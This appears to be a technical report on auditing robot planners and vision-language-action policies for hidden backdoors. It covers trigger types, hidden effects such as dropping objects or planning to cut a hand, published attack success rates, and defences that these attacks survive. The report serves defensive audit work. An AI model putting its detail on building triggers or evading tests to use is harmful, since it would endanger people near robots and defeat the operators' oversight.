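# Auditing learned robot components for hidden malicious behaviour

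## Learned parts of a robot and how a backdoor gets into them

Many robots now run on neural networks trained by someone other than the robot's operator. These networks are learned components, which are parts of the robot's software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules. Learned components let a robot respond to requests and work in rooms that no engineer planned for, but they also create a security problem that hand-written software does not have in the same form. Anyone who can influence the training may be able to hide a behaviour that stays dormant during ordinary tests and appears only when a chosen signal is present. Security researchers call this a backdoor, or a trojan. Auditing a learned component means looking for such behaviour, mostly before the robot starts working near people and sometimes while it works.

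### From a request to a movement

When someone tells a household robot to make coffee, the request goes first to the planner, the component that turns a goal into a sequence of steps. In most recent systems the planner is a large language model or a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) use the coffee request as their example in *MuTRAP*, where the planner takes a task description in ordinary language and returns a list of actions for a mobile robot. Other planners issue one step at a time. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) includes the standing instructions for one of these. The model receives the current camera image, the overall task and a memory of past events, and must return a single command that a two-armed robot can finish within ten seconds. For coffee, that might be "pick up the mug by its handle".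 Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a current model for this job. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, present it as an advance in video understanding and in coordinating tools.

Perception modules then turn camera data into estimates, such as where the mug is, which pixels belong to it and how it is tilted. These modules are usually neural networks too.

The command and the camera images now reach the policy, the component that turns what the robot senses at each moment into its next movements. The common kind today is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, a policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. *τ0-VLA* (2026) gives the standard definition, which amounts to

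a = π(o, s, c; θ)

where o is the set of current camera views, s the state of the robot's own joints, c the command and θ the network's weights. The output a is a "chunk", meaning the next H movements in a row. The robot carries them out and the policy runs again on fresh images. Google DeepMind's most capable model of this type is the one that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced in November 2026.

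The last part is the motor controller, which runs in a fast loop, reading the joint sensors and driving the motors toward those movement targets while keeping the robot stable and within its mechanical limits. Engineers have traditionally written the controller by hand, but *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a reference architecture from the group Grid Robotics, notes that on humanoid robots, large pretrained networks increasingly do this work too.

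In that architecture, commands travel down the chain and evidence travels back up. After the grasp, a verifier uses the wrist camera to check whether the mug is in the gripper. A separate monitor watches for emergencies and can stop the arm under fixed safety rules without waiting for the planner. Both may help guard against a tampered component, but the monitor may contain a small vision-language model and the verifier may also rely on a learned model, so an auditor who wants to count on either has to find out who trained its model.

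Real robots do not always keep these parts separate. *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that one learned policy can cover several levels, turning an instruction such as "make coffee" directly into motor commands. A planner can also skip the policy. In one evaluation the paper cites, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no robot-specific training, generated the target positions for a robot's hand directly.

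The layers also do not reliably check one another. "Pick up the knife" is a reasonable command in a kitchen, and an untampered policy will carry it out, so a tampered planner can do damage by giving that policy ordinary commands. A tampered policy can also do damage under an untampered planner, because the controller enforces limits on the robot's body and a harmful movement can stay within them.

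### Why nobody can read the weights

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights by small amounts until the outputs match the examples. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a mug, and a single weight means almost nothing on its own. An engineer therefore can't find the line that opens the gripper when the force gets too high and trace what leads to it, as they could in a conventional program.

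Researchers at Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia studied NEO-VLA, a policy whose main network has two billion weights, and found the visual information used for manipulation spread over many layers, according to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026). When they interfered with the network layer by layer, the early layers (0 to 10) had the largest effect on the predicted actions, while geometry, the look of the image and the language instruction each mattered most at a different depth. This is one model with an unusual design (it has no separate image encoder), so the exact layers will not carry over to others. The experiment also shows that opacity is a matter of degree, since interfering with a layer and watching the arm reveals something about the network. But that knowledge is statistical, and much weaker than being able to read a rule and check that nobody has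 added another.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody deliberately hid in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is an input condition, such as a word, an object in view or a starting pose of the arm. Al Nahian and colleagues compromised a kitchen planner so that a nonsense word in the request made it plan to find a knife and cut someone's hand.

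Two numbers describe such a model. Clean performance is how well it does its ordinary tasks when no trigger is present. Attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the hidden behaviour occurs. Imagine a robot that makes coffee properly in 47 of 50 ordinary runs and reaches for the knife in 45 of 50 runs with the trigger. Its clean performance is 94% and its attack success rate 90%. The attacker wants both to be high, and a buyer's acceptance test measures only the first. (It pays to check what a given paper counts as a success. For Al Nahian and colleagues it is a planner generating the harmful steps. Whether an arm then manages to complete them depends on the rest of the robot.)

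Robots also fail for ordinary reasons. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) sorts the failures of a planner working with a VLA model into wrong plans or instructions, wrong judgements about when a step was finished, and failed movements. A backdoor could cause any of these. It differs from an ordinary fault because someone intended it and a trigger activates it, but an observer cannot directly see the intent or the dependence on a trigger.

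In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI, a research programme on detecting trojans. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes false alarms as a major issue throughout, because detectors kept flagging networks that were merely badly trained. The report also identifies what it calls natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a network picks up from its data without anyone planting them, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger.

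Adversarial inputs are harder still to tell apart from triggers. An attacker crafts an adversarial input after training, by searching for a weakness in a network that nobody has tampered with. One example is a printed patch that makes an image classifier mislabel what the camera shows. A trigger instead relies on a response that training put into the network. Reese and colleagues concede that the two look very similar in behaviour, so a patch that reliably causes a strong error could be either. With language models, the two often differ in practice as well. According to Al Nahian and colleagues, adversarial text tends to work only with the prompt it was made for, while a trigger word works whatever the rest of the request contains.

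A conventional software flaw is in the code, where a security reviewer can look for it with established tools and an engineer can patch it. Reese and colleagues mention models on public repositories that carried ordinary malicious code of this kind, with no hidden trigger. Even a flawless code review would not find a backdoor in the weights. Some attacks fall between these two cases, because a downloaded model includes more than weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) lists its contents as learned weights, architecture definitions, text encoders and exported computation graphs, and considers a provider who alters the model's structure. An auditor who inspects only the weights would miss that change.

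### Where a third party can tamper

A backdoor can get in first through the training data, because developers of large models gather far more of it than anyone can check. Reese and colleagues describe how parts of some big public datasets are hosted on web domains that eventually expire. Whoever buys such a domain controls what later downloads from it contain.

A backdoor can also enter through the base model, since few robot companies train a policy from scratch. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, which anyone can download, learned from sources that include 100,000 hours of first-person human video. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that the model succeeded 71% of the time across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing, and Siemens is evaluating it. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with GR00T 2, but a customer who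 adds five demonstrations of a task inherits everything else from the base model. Users depend in the same way on world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change and that a robot can use to choose its actions. *When the World Lies* (2026) observes that retraining the largest world models from scratch may be infeasible for many users.

A customer's own fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor, but an operator cannot count on it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports that earlier backdoors in VLA models faded quickly once users trained on clean data, and then presents one built to persist through that training.

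Outside training services are a third way for a backdoor to get in. A company that rents machines to train or run its models trusts the provider's staff, other customers and security settings. Reese and colleagues recount how the security company Wiz found misconfigurations at SAP's AI platform and at Hugging Face, a large public host of models, that exposed private models to outsiders. A company that trains its models in-house must still trust its own staff, and Reese and colleagues also mention an intern at ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged the company's model training.

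A small add-on to a language model is the smallest opening for a backdoor, and the one an auditor might most easily overlook. Many robots send their requests to a general language model on a central server and use such an add-on to adapt it to their task. In the set-up that Al Nahian and colleagues study, the add-on is a "soft prompt", a short list of trained numbers that accompanies each request and steers the model towards a task such as kitchen work. They assume an attacker who either supplies the data for the add-on or has access to the service that tunes it, and who never touches the robot's hardware or the central model. Examining the central model alone would not reveal the backdoor, because it is in the add-on and its effect appears only when the two run together.

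Nobody has yet reported a hidden trigger of this sort in real use. Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most disclosed cases are academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts, and that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems when run on models from public repositories. That result is evidence against such an attack, but its strength depends on how well the detectors work.

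### What an auditor can get at

Buyers usually cannot check for these openings by inspecting the data and the training process. Reese and colleagues note that when a model comes from a vendor or a public repository, or is adapted from an existing model, the buyer often has little or no view of the original data and training. For this reason, TrojAI concentrated on examining finished models. Records of where a model came from help when they exist, but many audits have to start from the model alone.

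The tests an auditor can run depend on how much of the model they can access. With black-box access, the auditor can only give inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass between layers while the network runs) and the gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out what each permits. A black-box auditor can run test sets, try suspicious inputs by hand and use search methods that need only outputs. A white-box auditor can also follow the gradients towards inputs that cause misbehaviour, study or manipulate the internal activity, and retrain the model to see what behaviour surfaces. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, training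 data and the developer's own test results.

They argue that a black-box auditor, who has the weakest of these positions, has to guess which inputs matter because a model has so many possible ones. They cite backdoors among the failures for which such testing has proved unreliable. Their argument concerns AI systems in general, but it applies fairly strongly to robots, where the input is a stream of images, joint positions and words, and each trial takes time.

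An auditor will often have different levels of access to different parts of the same robot. The policy may be an open model whose weights the operator holds, while the planner runs on a vendor's server and can only be queried. The auditor can read every number in a soft prompt, but this add-on has an effect only through a central model that may be closed.

### What a passed audit is worth

Say the auditor has done the work and found nothing. What does a passed audit entitle the operator to believe? It cannot be that the robot has no backdoor, since, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge, a detector can always miss one. A more careful answer treats the pass as evidence and asks how far it should move the operator's opinion. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the component has a backdoor. Let d be the audit's detection rate, here the share of backdoored models that it flags, and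 f its false-alarm rate, the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a backdoor is there despite the pass is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 1%, d is 80% and f is 10%. A pass then lowers the risk of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 450. If the audit would catch only 20% of the backdoors a real attacker might use, a pass lowers the risk only to about 1 in 110, and the audit is hardly worth the fee.

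Nobody knows p for robots because no one has found a case in the wild. The false-alarm rate is the easiest of the three to estimate, provided the auditor has enough clean models of the same kind. Most of the difficulty is in estimating d, because it depends on the trigger, the component, the auditor's access and whether the attacker knew which tests to expect.

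## The triggers and hidden behaviours an audit must find

An auditor who tries thousands of odd words on a robot will never find a backdoor triggered by the starting pose of its arm. Every audit method assumes something about where the trigger is and what the hidden behaviour looks like, so its detection rate applies only to backdoors that fit those assumptions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) sorts the triggers that researchers have used against VLA models into words, pixels, physical objects and robot states, and the effects into aimless deviation, hijacking towards a chosen goal, and slow drift. Attacks on planners fit the same scheme fairly well. A single forced action in the middle of an otherwise normal task should be a fourth category of effect.

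### What sets a backdoor off

The nonsense word in the kitchen planner is the simplest kind of trigger, but one planner can contain many such words. In their MuTRAP attack, Al Nahian and colleagues put up to 20 trigger words into one planner, and even the least reliable of the 20 produced 98.1% of the intended harmful steps. In another version, a second word triggered a different plan, to put a cat on the stove and switch the stove on. An auditor who stops after finding one trigger word may therefore miss 19 others.

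Some word triggers are easy to set off by accident. A crude version of the attack with ten triggers produced the harmful plan in response to unrelated words in up to 71.6% of cases, so a tester adding random words to requests would notice it almost at once. The refined version did so in at most 2.5% of cases, which still gives a patient tester some chance of finding it.

Triggers in the camera image range from artificial marks to household objects. *BadVLA* (2025) used a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. The block still worked when it covered only 1% of the image, though somewhat less reliably, and it worked about as well in a corner as in the centre. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined a red dot in the top-left corner of the image with the word "carefully" at the end of the request. The attack still succeeded every time with the dot alone, but in only 1% of trials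 with the word alone.

The dot's appearance mattered little, since a triangle, a dot twice the size and a dot at 20% opacity all worked. But moving the dot to the centre of the image cut attack success to 31%, and to 0.5% in a second model whose backdoor had never involved a word. An auditor who tested that second model by pasting red marks into the middle of images would have seen almost nothing wrong. The two papers' findings on position conflict, so an auditor can't count on a trigger working wherever it appears.

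An auditor also cannot assume that one kind of input matters most. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared many attacks on VLA models and added their own backdoor, BackdoorVLA, which is triggered by the word "magic" in the request together with an object in view, such as a popcorn container. The backdoor worked in 66.7% of trials when built to respond to the word alone, and in 46.2% when built to respond to the object alone. The version that used both worked in 58.4%, less often than the word-only version. This is roughly the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found, although the two research groups share many members. Which input dominates seems to depend on the model and on the behaviour the attacker wants.

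Physical objects deserve separate attention as triggers because anyone can bring one into a room. GoBA, a backdoor that several later papers use as a test case, responds to an ordinary three-dimensional object in the scene. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* points out that the attacker then needs no access to the model while the robot is running and can just put the object where the camera can see it. The object might also turn up by chance, or never appear in the auditor's test room.

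The last group of triggers involves nothing unusual in the request or the scene. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly altered starting pose of a six-jointed arm. The imagined attacker is a maintenance technician who resets the joints during calibration. Such access is hard to get, and someone who had it could do damage in cruder ways, but the altered pose leaves no trace, and a search over words or image patches would not find it.

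In *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a pattern in the robot's own past actions. The language model that controls the robot behaves normally until the record of those actions matches the pattern. A test routine that resets the robot before every task might never build up the history needed to activate the trigger. *StepTrigger* (2026) similarly uses a legged robot's contact state (roughly, which feet are on the ground), and other researchers have used the movements of bystanders.

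### What the robot then does

The most common attacks only make the robot fail at its task. *TMT* (2026), a paper on catching backdoors during operation, shows three attacks on the same task from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. The arm is told to put a can of alphabet soup and some tomato sauce into a basket. In one of the attacks, BadVLA, the arm moves away from the objects when a white patch is in view, but the attacker has not chosen a specific action for it to perform instead.

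Such failures can look ordinary. In *BadVLA*, the triggered movements start normally and gradually leave the intended path until the gripper misses the object. *SilentDrift* (2026) is designed around this gradual drift. Small deviations add up within each chunk of movements because the policy gets no new images until the chunk ends. The deviations also begin and end smoothly, so there is no jolt for a sensor to detect.

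A forced action is more precise. In DropVLA, the gripper opens and drops whatever it is holding, and Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of the trigger appearing. The average delay was under 0.01 seconds. In the simulation, they switched the trigger on as the arm lifted an object, which is when letting go does the most harm. An auditor can look for specific actions, since only a few are dangerous on their own. But a gripper opens in nearly every pick-and-place task, so only the timing of the forced opening is abnormal.

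In the third effect, the robot competently performs the wrong task. When *TMT* runs GoBA on the soup task, the arm ignores the soup and the sauce, and instead approaches a "toxic box", grasps it and carries it off. This effect is the hardest to recognise because the handling is, in the paper's words, "locally coherent". The usual signs of trouble (a jerky path, an empty gripper, a stalled arm or too much force) may all be absent, because each movement is one that an untampered policy would make if asked for the box.

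An observer has to compare the behaviour with the request to notice the problem, which takes a person or a model that understands both. Even then, the evidence is ambiguous. A test that scores task completion will record a failure if the robot picks up the wrong object, but robots also do this by mistake, and a robot that moves a box first may only be clearing its way.

A malicious plan can also look normal until a late step. In a demonstration on a real mobile robot with a toy knife and a toy hand, Al Nahian and colleagues asked the planner to serve an apple and added the trigger word. The plan was to find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab the knife and cut the hand. The first five steps are a sensible way to serve an apple, so a monitor that judged each step separately would have no reason to flag any before the sixth.

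Competent hijacking is also the hardest effect for an attacker to achieve, at least when the attacker wants an exact result. Li and colleagues counted BackdoorVLA as successful only when the robot reproduced an entire predefined action sequence. The attack succeeded 58.4% of the time on average across three VLA models, ranging from 81.5% on the LIBERO tasks that vary the object to 28.1% on LIBERO-10, a set of ten more diverse tasks with few demonstrations of each. Because a near miss counts as a failed attack even if the robot abandoned the user's task, the 58.4% probably understates how often the robot misbehaved. It is also not comparable with the figures near 100% for attacks that only need the robot to fail.

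### How often the attacks work

The table gives the main results for the attacks with published rates. Figures in brackets are for the same kind of model without a backdoor.

| Attack | Trigger | Hidden effect | Tested on | Clean performance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuTRAP (Al Nahian and colleagues) | Word in the request | Harmful plan | Language models; VirtualHome simulator for clean tasks | 44.5–70.7% (37.4–68.8%) | 97.3–100% |
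| *BadVLA* | Patch, mug or stick in view | Task fails | LIBERO | 93.3–100% (95.0–98.3%) | 96.1–98.3% |
| INFUSE (*Inject Once Survive Later*) | Blue mug in view | Task fails | LIBERO | 92.2–98.0% (95.1–98.1%) | 95.3% |
| | | | Franka arm | 28.3% (29.3%) | 79.8% |
| State Backdoor (Guo and colleagues) | Starting pose | Task fails | SO-101 arm | 78.6–97.1% (80.4–100%) | 89.5–98.3% |
| DropVLA (Xu and colleagues) | Red dot, with or without a word | Gripper opens | LIBERO | 95.5–99.2% of the untampered model's | 98.2–100% |
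| BackdoorVLA (Li and colleagues) | Word and object | Exact other sequence | LIBERO | 61.0–87.6% | 58.4% |
| | | | Franka arm | 60% | 50% |

The last column mixes several measures. Al Nahian and colleagues give each harmful step equal weight, so a plan that finds and grabs the knife but cuts nothing scores two thirds. They also report a "clean data accuracy" of 99.4% to 100%, which measures only the absence of harmful steps, so a useless but harmless plan would still pass.

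The table instead uses their test in VirtualHome, a household simulator, where the tampered planners did slightly better on average than the untampered ones, although success rates on single tasks changed greatly. With Llama-2-7B as the underlying language model, success at "work on computer" fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while "watch TV" rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A buyer who also had an untampered version of the planner might notice such a change, but most buyers have only the one model.

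*BadVLA* and *Inject Once Survive Later* do not report a plain share of trials at all. Both use a formula that compares the tampered model with an untampered one:

attack success = min(1, (1 − Sₜ/Cₜ) × S₀/C₀)

S is the tampered model's success at its ordinary task, and C is the untampered model's. The subscript t means that the trigger is present, and 0 means that it is absent. The first factor measures how much the trigger worsens the robot's performance, and the second lowers the score for any loss of clean performance.

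A real-robot task in *Inject Once Survive Later*, knocking over a chosen object, shows why the comparison with an untampered robot matters. Without the blue mug, the tampered robot succeeded in 44% of runs and the untampered robot in 46%. With the mug present, the rates were 8% and 45%. The formula gives (1 − 8/45) × 44/46, or 78.6%. Counting the tampered robot's failed runs with the mug present would give 92%, but the untampered robot also failed in 55% of its own runs with the mug.

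Li and colleagues use the simple count when they retest BadVLA, but warn that it cannot separate the attack's effect from the model's own weakness. The same problem appears in Guo and colleagues' simulator results. On LIBERO's long tasks, one of their tampered policies succeeded in 48.3% of ordinary runs and so failed in 51.7%. They report an attack success rate of 45.7%, defined as the share of triggered runs in which the attack makes the task fail. If that counts every failed run, the robot failed less often with the trigger than without it. The result is hard to read as evidence of a working backdoor, whatever the figures on easier tasks.

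Tampering is harder to detect in a robot that often fails anyway, because ordinary failures can look like the effects of a trigger. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, the untampered Franka arm put an object into a box in only 18% of runs, and the tampered arm did so in 2% of runs when the trigger, a mug, was present. An auditor who happened to include the mug might see ten failures in a row, but an untampered arm would produce the same result about one time in seven.

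### Which ordinary checks they pass

When the trigger is absent, the models perform close to normal in every paper that gives a figure for comparison. Several also passed checks that a cautious engineer might add to an acceptance test.

Compressing camera images or adding noise to them is an easy way to destroy a trigger that depends on fine detail. But BadVLA kept an average attack success of 97.7% at 20% image quality and 94.1% under the heaviest noise tested. INFUSE kept 87.5% and 91.5% in similar tests. This is not very surprising when the trigger is a mug, which is still recognisable in a poor photograph. Cleaning up the image also does little against a trigger that is not in it. Guo and colleagues' backdoor, which has such a trigger, still worked in 86% of triggered runs at half image quality.

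Guo and colleagues also tested two defences from outside robotics. Fine-pruning is meant to eliminate the backdoor by removing neurons. Removing up to 10% of neurons left attack success above 90% and made the robot worse at its ordinary work. Semantic Shield, which steers a model's visual attention towards meaningful parts of the scene, lowered average attack success only from 90.0% to 89.7%.

Checking the wording of requests worked a little better against BackdoorVLA. Li and colleagues had a separate language model judge whether each request contained a trigger, which lowered attack success on one policy from 75.4% to 54.7%. Randomly altering the text made no difference. Adding an instruction to perform only normal tasks reduced both attack success and ordinary task success to zero.

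Al Nahian and colleagues did not test any defences, so their results don't show whether an existing scanner for language models would find their trigger words. They argue, however, that using many separate triggers should weaken methods that look for a single one.

Two of the papers contradict each other on whether a customer's own training removes a backdoor. *BadVLA* reports average attack success between 90.6% and 97.9% after further training for new tasks. *Inject Once Survive Later* repeated the training with clean data and measured 31.7% for the same attack on LIBERO. It attributes the difference to BadVLA's reliance on the attacker influencing the customer's training, which an outsider normally could not do. The later result seems closer to what a real customer would experience.

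Fine-tuning on clean data does little to protect the customer against INFUSE, which still had an attack success rate of 95.3% afterwards. On π0.5, a different VLA model, the rate was 85.9%. Resetting up to a fifth of the network's modules, as an auditor might do on finding something suspicious, lowered attack success only to 90.4%. An audit should therefore examine a downloaded model both before and after the customer fine-tunes it.

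### From the simulator to a real arm

In all of these laboratory demonstrations, researchers measured backdoors they had built themselves. Most of the high figures come from LIBERO, where the lighting never changes and the camera view stays much the same. The demonstrations show that a learned component can carry such behaviour and still do its job, but they are a poor guide to how often an attack would work in a particular kitchen or warehouse.

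Results on physical arms are mixed. DropVLA's success rate fell from nearly 100% in simulation to 20% over 200 trials on a Franka arm, with a small blue cube as the trigger. Xu and colleagues connect this drop to their finding about position, since the cube moves in the image as the arm and camera move. Li and colleagues also report 20% for this attack, under its earlier name TabVLA, on the same kind of arm and with the same tasks. The two papers may well describe a single experiment, so they should not count as independent confirmation. BackdoorVLA produced its exact sequences in half of its real trials.

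Guo and colleagues tested BadVLA on the SO-101, a cheap 3D-printed arm, and the attack succeeded in 54.4% to 76.2% of triggered runs, depending on the task and the model. TrojanRobot, an older attack that tampers with the robot's visual perception module, succeeded in 35.8% to 71.2%. Both ranges may understate how well the attacks can work, because researchers presenting a new attack have little reason to optimise the older ones.

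The researchers' own joint-angle attack did better on the physical arm than in simulation, where it ranged from 43.2% to 90.1%. They attribute its reliability to the trigger, because a joint angle does not change with the light or the viewpoint. If that holds on other robots, the most practical real-world triggers could be the ones an auditor working with images and words is least likely to try.

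The range of robots is narrow too. The policies are open research models such as OpenVLA (2024), and the tasks are mostly short and done on a table. Al Nahian and colleagues left out proprietary language models because they could not modify them. Their real-robot demonstration shows that an arm can carry out a harmful plan, but they did not measure how often it does. None of these results gives a rate for a large commercial model working through a full day of varied tasks.

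The low real-world success rates should only partly reassure an operator. Xu and colleagues tested one object in one place, and an attacker targeting a particular building could choose a trigger that suits it. An attack that works one time in five may also be enough for an attacker who can leave a blue cube on a workbench for a month.

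## Testing the robot from outside

The most direct audit is to run the robot many times and watch what it does. This needs only black-box access, so an operator can do it even when the planner is a closed model on a vendor's server. It also tests the planner, policy and controller together, as they will run in deployment. If the robot never misbehaves, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs and, even more, on the situations the auditor tested.

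### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that each trial contains the trigger with probability p and that the trigger always works. One trial misses the backdoor with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the hidden behaviour at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger is a blue mug and one test scene in 100 happens to contain one, 50 trials have about a 40% chance of revealing the backdoor, and 300 trials have about a 95% chance. If the trigger doesn't always work, the chance of revealing the backdoor in each trial is the probability that the trigger is present multiplied by the probability that it works. On a real arm, DropVLA's blue cube trigger worked in 20% of trials. At that rate, the auditor would need about 1,500 trials instead of 300 for the same 95% chance.

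In practice the auditor does not know p and has to reason in the other direction, from a clean record to a limit on how often the robot misbehaves. Let q be the true rate of misbehaviour per trial. The 95% upper bound on q is the rate at which n clean trials in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

q ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the fact that ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

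*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ten LIBERO tasks with 50 trials each, a common test budget for VLA models. If all 500 rollouts are clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of misbehaviour is about 3/500, or 0.6%. A robot that misbehaved in 0.5% of its tasks would pass such a test about one time in twelve, and at 200 tasks a day it would misbehave once a day on average. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 clean rollouts. At two minutes each, these would take one robot 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months of running day and night.

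The rule also assumes that the auditor saw no bad runs, but robots fail too often for that. The three policies that Zhao and colleagues tested succeeded in 96.2% to 98.4% of their 500 standard trials, so each failed between 8 and 19 times. The auditor therefore has to count something rarer than failure, such as grasping an object that nobody asked for, and define it before the trials begin. This works for a backdoor that makes the robot do something distinctive, but it is little help in detecting one that only makes the task fail.

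### Conditions the trials never include

The misbehaviour rate that testing estimates is an average over the conditions the auditor sampled. If the trigger is a mug and no test scene contains a mug, no number of rollouts will reveal the misbehaviour. After 300,000 clean rollouts, the upper bound of 1 in 100,000 would be correct, but only for rooms without mugs. The same arithmetic works well for a gearbox, because nobody chooses its failure conditions to evade the test. An attacker can choose a condition the tests leave out and then create it deliberately, so the rate of misbehaviour on the day of an attack may be close to 100%.

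Trying every possible trigger is feasible only for the simplest ones. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2, which underlies one of the planners that Al Nahian and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An auditor could test every single-token trigger in 32,000 requests by adding each token to a request in turn. There are 32,000², or about 1.02 billion, ordered two-token triggers. Testing them all would take almost four months with a planner that answered 100 requests a second, and about 3,900 years with a robot that acted out each request for two minutes. Testing every three-token trigger would take even the planner more than 10,000 years. These figures cover only text triggers and ignore where in the request the tokens appear.

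Careless attackers are much easier to catch. The crude version of the MuTRAP attack responded to unrelated words so often that testing three random words would probably expose it. The refined version's highest measured response rate was 2.5%. At that rate, a tester would need about 120 random words for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan. Testing that many takes a few minutes if the planner only has to write text.

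An auditor can also narrow the search by assuming something about the trigger. If it is one of 200 household objects, in one of nine parts of the camera image, there are 1,800 scenes to test, which takes 60 hours at two minutes each. A policy that ordinarily fails 4% of the time would fail in about 72 of them, and the auditor could rerun those scenes with and without the object to see whether the failure depends on it. This test would rarely miss a trigger that works 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of detecting one that works 20% of the time, the auditor would have to run every scene 14 times, which takes 840 hours. A clean result would justify a fairly strong conclusion about those 200 objects, but none about other kinds of trigger.

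### What simulation adds and loses

Simulation makes numbers like these practical. A physics simulator can run many copies of a robot at once, reset each scene instantly and let the arm drop things without breaking them. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) say in *FATE-VLA* that large searches for failures on real robots are currently impractical because of cost, the effort of resetting scenes, safety and limited hardware. A simulator also lets the auditor set conditions exactly, such as a joint angle or the position of a patch in the image.

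Simulation is less faithful than physical testing, so a simulated trigger may not affect the policy as the real one would. The DropVLA attack lost most of its reliability on a real arm, while the joint-angle trigger became more reliable. An audit in simulation could therefore flag a backdoor that barely works on the real robot, or miss one that works well there.

Video models are a newer kind of simulator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a robot's four cameras will show if the robot moves through a given series of poses. The policy acts on the generated images, the model generates the next ones, and the cycle repeats. To add an object, the tester describes it in words and an image editor puts it into the first frame. In a physics simulator, someone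 would first have to build a three-dimensional model of the object, so trying hundreds of possible physical triggers takes much less work with a video model.

The researchers checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the versions accurately. For the best policy, it also predicted which changes to a scene would reduce success most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. But the predicted rates were lower than the real ones, so an auditor could not use them in the rule of three to get a valid bound for the real robot. The simulator was also unreliable at modelling contact with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. An auditor could mistake the effect of such an object for the effect of a trigger.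 Each episode lasted only eight seconds, which is probably too short to test for a trigger that depends on a long history of the robot's actions.

The same team used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team then set up both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. Searching in simulation and confirming on hardware is a sensible way to divide the work, but the real trials only check what the simulator flagged, so they would miss any trigger it failed to reproduce.

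*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) looks for valid confidence intervals from a few real trials and many simulated ones, which could reduce the 10,000 hours of robot time. But these intervals describe average performance over a chosen distribution of environments, so they don't cover how the robot behaves around the mug, which is in none of those environments.

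### Searching for failures instead of sampling them

Directed search uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one, and it is much better at finding ordinary failures than random testing, which ignores those results. The method of Kanwal and colleagues starts by generating a batch of random scenes and running the one least like those already tried. Once there has been at least one success and one failure, it trains a small statistical model to predict failure from the object's type, position and orientation. It then favours scenes where the model predicts failure.

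Kanwal and colleagues gave each method 200 simulated trials of a simple task, picking up one of seven objects, and repeated the test ten times. GR00T-N1.6, an earlier relative of NVIDIA's GR00T 2, failed in 35.6% of trials with random scenes and 65.3% with scenes chosen by the guided search. For the policy π0, the figures were 54.0% and 73.7%. Choosing scenes only for their variety made GR00T-N1.6 fail in 36.5% of trials, barely more than with random scenes, so nearly all of the guided search's gain came from learning where failures occur.

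That is a problem when the target is a backdoor, because the search has nothing to learn from until it has triggered the backdoor. Before that, a scene that nearly contains the trigger may look the same as any other, and ordinary failures keep steering the search towards the robot's ordinary weaknesses. Some triggers are easier to find because an inexact version still has some effect. DropVLA's red dot, for example, still had some effect at the centre of the image, and a search that found this could follow it to the corner where the dot nearly always works.

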